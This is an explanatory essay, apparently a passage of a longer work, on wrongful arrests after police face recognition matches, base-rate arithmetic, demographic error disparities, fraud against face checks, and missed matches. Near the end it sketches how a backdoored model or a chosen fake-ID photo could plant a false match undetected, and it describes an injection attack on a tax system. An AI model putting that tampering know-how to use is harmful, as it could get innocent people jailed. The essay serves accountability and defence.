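
In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and false documents to take money from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for her with Clearview AI, whose gallery holds more than 60 billion pictures from websites and social media, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. The results included a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee.

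The police had security footage of the suspect, but the match was based on a picture from the suspect's fake identity card. Lipps argues in her complaint that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the footage (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026).

A gallery of that size will contain lookalikes for almost anyone. A threshold that allows one false match in four billion comparisons is about right for twelve million mugshots, but it would produce about 15 false matches in 60 billion comparisons if the comparisons were independent. Those matches would show fewer different strangers, because many of the pictures are of the same people.

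A Fargo detective received the result and asked for charges. Carmenaty (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*, reports Lipps's allegations that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and had no unexplained money, and that he did not disclose that the match came from the fake card. Lipps also alleges that the West Fargo police, who had run the search, did not think the match alone was strong enough to justify charges.

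A prosecutor and a judge then approved the warrant. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) reports that Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, cited both reviews when he defended the case. But a reviewer who sees only the detective's summary can't correct what it leaves out, so if Lipps's account is right, the two approvals added very little support to the original match.

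US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) and the complaint both say she spent six months in jail. But the police timeline gives her release date as 23 December and the complaint gives it as 24 December, which makes 162 or 163 days, a little over five months.

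The face match may not explain all of Lipps's time in jail. She spent the first 108 days in Tennessee, where the authorities were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. Fargo police could not tell whether those violations or her fight against extradition kept her there so long, according to Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*. She was held for the remaining 55 days or so in North Dakota on the fraud charges, because she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond.

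Her bank records cleared her by showing that she was in Tennessee when the thefts took place. The Fargo police had not contacted her before the arrest, and the first interview in the police timeline is dated 19 December, 158 days after the arrest. Prosecutors dropped the charges within a week of that interview, but by then she had lost her home and her car.

Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. Zibolski conceded in March 2026 that the department had overlooked steps and called the case largely a training problem, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026).

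### A photograph of a screen

The case against Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, began with a poor photograph. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl under twelve away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. In the photographs, the man's face is blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville apparently used these photographs for its face recognition search, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed for Dillon.

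A sergeant there reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features." That figure is a similarity score on one product's scale, not the probability that Dillon was the man police were looking for. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not tell the detective how many candidates there were or what they scored, so the detective could not tell whether the next candidate had scored 60 or 92.

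An officer then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager. She knew the suspect as a regular customer, but she had been busy that night and had not seen everything he did. She picked Dillon's photograph and wrote that she was completely sure.

Her choice depended on the search result, so it was not independent evidence. The search had picked Dillon out of a large gallery because he resembled the man in the picture, while the police chose the other five people for their resemblance to Dillon. An innocent man found this way will often look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up does.

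Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time, and an innocent suspect 10 percent of the time if the police found him without a face search. Her choice then multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. If a face search supplied the innocent suspect, she might pick him 50 percent of the time, because the search selects people who look like the culprit. Her choice would then multiply the odds by only 1.2. These percentages are invented, but it is hard to avoid some weakening of the witness's evidence when the suspect comes from a face search.

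Other evidence pointed away from Dillon. He lived more than 300 miles away, so he was unlikely to be a regular at the McDonald's. Number-plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. He told the detective by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the detective left all of this out of the warrant application. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. He sued in June 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

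The same sheriff's office ran a search that led to the arrest of Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, for car theft. He spent nearly three months in jail before the state dropped all charges in May 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the arrest of a 38-year-old man, called "Nick" in the article, by Jacksonville officers. The arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge his case, but a police report survived, so a wrongful arrest can keep doing harm long after the charges are gone.

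### The Kentucky ruling

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A detective ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man, according to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026).

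The results matched the man at the counter to two different people, so at least one was wrong. Osorio's complaint does not explain why the detective chose him, and alleges that he and the suspect had different haircuts, head shapes and facial features. Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

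The ruling is important but limited. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The detective denies wrongdoing and could still win. Other courts don't have to follow a single district judge's decision. But Meredith refused, for now, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. This doctrine often ends lawsuits against police before trial. Officers elsewhere now have less reason to assume that it will cover an arrest based on a match alone.

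### Is a match treated as a lead?

Police forces that use face recognition usually argue that a match is only a lead, which an investigator has to confirm by other means. This principle is sound, because anonymous tips can also be wrong and police would be foolish to ignore every tip for that reason.

It is also the only safe way to use a search without a threshold. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, the culprit is in the gallery in 600 of them, and an excellent algorithm ranks him first in 95 percent of those. The first candidate is the culprit in 570 searches and an innocent person in the other 430, so 43 percent of the leads are wrong, mostly because the culprit was not in the gallery.

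The rules in these cases were mostly consistent with the principle. Jacksonville Beach's written policy called results "strictly investigative leads", and Osorio's complaint describes a similar rule in Florence. Fargo apparently had no policy at the time. Zibolski maintained that his officers had taken further steps without AI, but Lipps's bank records show that they did not take the most important one.

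Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in September 2023 after a face match. The arresting officer later testified under oath that an arrest based on a face match required corroboration and that there had been none, according to the court filing quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

Some officers have also failed to disclose the match. In an Ohio case, a detective told a judge that police had "received an identification" and did not mention face recognition, even though analysts had warned the detective that the result was only a lead, according to *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) by the defence lawyers' association NACDL. The trial court excluded the evidence from a search of the suspect. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025 and sent the case back, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*,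 and litigation continued into 2026. Unlike the other cases, this one concerns whether the search was lawful, and nobody has established that the police had the wrong man.

Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. In more than half, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a line-up. The table shows six of the cases. The jail times come from the complaints and the police timeline.

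| Person arrested | Police who relied on the match | Visual check after the match | Time in jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | An officer compared the faces | 10 days |
| Michael Oliver, 2019 | Detroit | Photo line-up | 3 days |
| Robert Williams, 2020 | Detroit | Photo line-up | About 30 hours |
| Robert Dillon, 2024 | Jacksonville Beach | Photo line-up | One night |
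| Angela Lipps, 2025 | Fargo | The detective's own judgment | 162 or 163 days |
| Jalil Richardson, charges dropped 2026 | Jacksonville | Photo line-up | Nearly 3 months |

Fifteen is small compared with the number of searches police run, but the count is certainly incomplete. The complaint's list of named cases leaves out Osorio, for example. Nobody publishes how many arrests follow face searches, so no one can calculate an error rate from the known cases.

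The known cases also suggest that many others stay hidden. Lipps, Dillon, Richardson and Osorio all lived far from the crime, and so did Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested for a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Searches of large galleries do return distant strangers, but distance also makes a false match easy to disprove. An innocent person who lives a mile from the crime scene and was home alone at the time has no bank records from another state to prove their innocence, and may well accept a plea bargain.

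Better rules would help at some steps. Detroit and Indiana forbid an arrest based only on a match followed by a photo line-up, which would have covered Dillon's case. The Fargo Police Department has since adopted a policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, of submitting every picture of the suspect from an incident. In Lipps's case, that would have included the security footage as well as the fake card. But part of the stated reason for the policy is to get a broader pool of suspects, which would contain more innocent people. The extra pictures help only if someone drops the candidates who match one picture but not the others.

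### What a watchlist produces

A live watchlist works differently, because the system has a threshold and the person is standing in front of the officer. Suppose a million people walk past the cameras and 100 of them are wanted. The system recognises 80 percent of wanted people and raises one false alert per 10,000 others. It then produces

100 × 0.8 = 80 true alerts and

999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 100 false alerts.

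Only 80 of the 180 alerts, or 44 percent, are correct, although the system makes the right decision for about 99.99 percent of the people who pass. It also misses 20 wanted people. If only ten of the million people were wanted, the system would give 8 true alerts and still about 100 false ones, so 93 percent of the alerts would be wrong. The share of correct alerts therefore depends as much on where police put the cameras and whom they put on the list as on the algorithm.

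Britain's Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in a year, according to published figures. That is at most one per 300,000 faces, about a thirtieth of the rate in this example. At the police's rate, the example would have three or four false alerts instead of 100, and about 96 percent of its alerts would be right.

The Manchester session described earlier had no false alerts among 34,400 faces. At a rate of one per 10,000, it would have produced 3.4 on average, and the chance of none would have been about 3 percent. So the true rate there was probably lower too, although a single session is too little data to tell by how much.

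The forces themselves reported these figures, and officers decide on the spot whether an alert is false. They are more likely to get this right than a detective with a picture from another state, because they can look at the person and ask for a document. A false alert in the street usually means a few minutes' delay and some humiliation for an innocent person. That is still a real harm, particularly for someone the system flags repeatedly because he resembles a man on the list.

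### Who is more likely to be matched wrongly

The risk of a false match varies between demographic groups. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST, is still the largest public study of the problem. It tested 189 algorithms on photographs of more than eight million people. With the same threshold for everyone, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They tended to be higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. Many algorithms had high rates for people from East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, but some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matters.

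Misses varied much less between groups than false matches did, usually by a factor below three. An algorithm can therefore recognise people in two groups about equally well but be far worse at telling the members of one group apart. A system owner who checks only how often honest users get in won't notice this difference.

Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2019, but NIST's current results still show such differences, and some products in use are old. In its test of the algorithm behind the British police's national search, the National Physical Laboratory ran searches for people who were not in the gallery. At one setting, the system wrongly returned somebody in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men.

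A stricter threshold can reduce the gap. In 2023, the laboratory tested the London force's algorithm and found no significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at the threshold the police used, but more false alerts for Black people at looser ones. But eight of the ten people whom the London cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. Ten alerts are too few to show whether the system was more likely to wrongly flag Black people unless we also know what share of the passers-by were Black. If 60 percent were, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent of the time if 40 percent were.

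The American arrests are just as hard to interpret. The first six people whose wrongful arrests became public were all Black, but Dillon is white. Higher false match rates for Black people could explain the early pattern, but so could their over-representation in galleries of booking photographs, or detectives running more face searches in some neighbourhoods than in others. All three probably contribute.

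### Impostors who get in

When an impostor passes a face check, the victim may never learn which part of the system failed. The clearest cases come from prosecutions.

In 2021 Chinese prosecutors described how two people in Shanghai had deceived the face check of a government tax system. They bought high-quality photographs and personal details, used software to make the faces move, and fed the resulting videos to the system through a phone whose camera signal they had replaced. This injection attack let them issue false invoices with a total face value of about 500 million yuan (about $76 million at the time). The loss in tax would have been smaller.

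A New Jersey man collected California unemployment benefits in other people's names. He made fake driving licences with the victims' details and photographs of himself in various wigs, then took matching selfies for the company that checked applicants' identities. The face comparison worked as designed, since both pictures showed the same man, but the document check failed to catch the fake licences.

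Neither fraud required changing a neural network, since the first defeated the camera and the second defeated the paperwork. Official fraud totals reveal little about how typical this is, because they rarely separate impostors who beat a face check from those who used a stolen password, or from customers who rented out their accounts.

### People the system misses

When a face recognition system misses a suspect, the error is seldom recorded. The algorithm used in London misses about one wanted person in nine even when nobody tries to evade it. Suspects who wear an adversarial patch or keep their heads down add to those misses, but the police cannot tell whether a suspect evaded recognition or never passed the camera.

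People whom a face system wrongly rejects notice the error, and some are badly harmed by it. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, lost access to the Uber Eats app, and with it his work, in 2021 after its face check repeatedly failed to match his selfies with his photograph. He brought a discrimination claim with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission. Uber settled it in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software worked less well for Black couriers. But the case does show that a false non-match can put someone out of work, rather than just make them type a passcode, when they have no quick way to reach a person who can overrule it.

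Some honest users are predictably at risk of being rejected, such as teenagers who have grown up since they enrolled and people whose faces have changed through injury, surgery or illness. An operator can offer them another way to prove their identity, such as visiting a branch, instead of loosening the threshold for everybody. This costs money, and the alternative has to be as secure as the face check or fraudsters will choose it.

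### How much of the harm came from attacks

Attacks caused the fraud cases, but no one has alleged that they caused the wrongful arrests. The people who sued blame poor pictures, hurried detectives and a lack of rules. This evidence suggests that much of the documented harm to innocent people has come from careless use of systems that nobody had tampered with.

Ordinary investigations would probably not reveal a backdoor. The cases here provide no evidence of one in a deployed system, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because investigators do not seem to have forensically examined the model in any of these cases.

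A deliberate false match could look like an ordinary error. If someone edited a police supplier's model so that a burglar's face matched an innocent man's, a search with the burglar's picture would return the innocent man's name and a high score. When his alibi held up, everyone could blame the dark picture, the huge gallery, or the tendency of such systems to sometimes confuse people. The prosecutor would drop the charges, the force would promise more training, and nobody would examine the weights. A backdoor that hides a wanted man is even safer for the attacker, because no innocent person is accused and able to complain.

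Defendants have had trouble examining far simpler faults, and one who can't obtain the list of candidates from a face search is very unlikely to obtain the model. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale after a search with a poor photograph. The algorithm had given the result a low confidence rating. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but according to Dillon's lawyers, he did not get enough information about the system before trial to challenge it.

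A criminal may be able to mislead a face search without tampering with the model. The picture behind Lipps's arrest came from a fake identity card, and whoever makes such a card chooses the photograph. It could show a stranger, a blend of two faces or a computer-generated face, and a search with it would then lead police away from the person who carried the card. Nobody has claimed that this happened in Fargo, and a chance resemblance is enough to explain the match. But a detective who searches with a picture supplied by the suspect should at least compare it with the security footage first.

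Investigators could separate some deliberate matches from ordinary ones if they kept the search picture, the exact version of the model, and the full list of candidates with their scores. They could then run the same two pictures through an unrelated product. Real lookalikes will often score high on both. One disagreement between the products proves little, but several involving the same person, with good pictures taken on different days, would be much harder to explain as chance.
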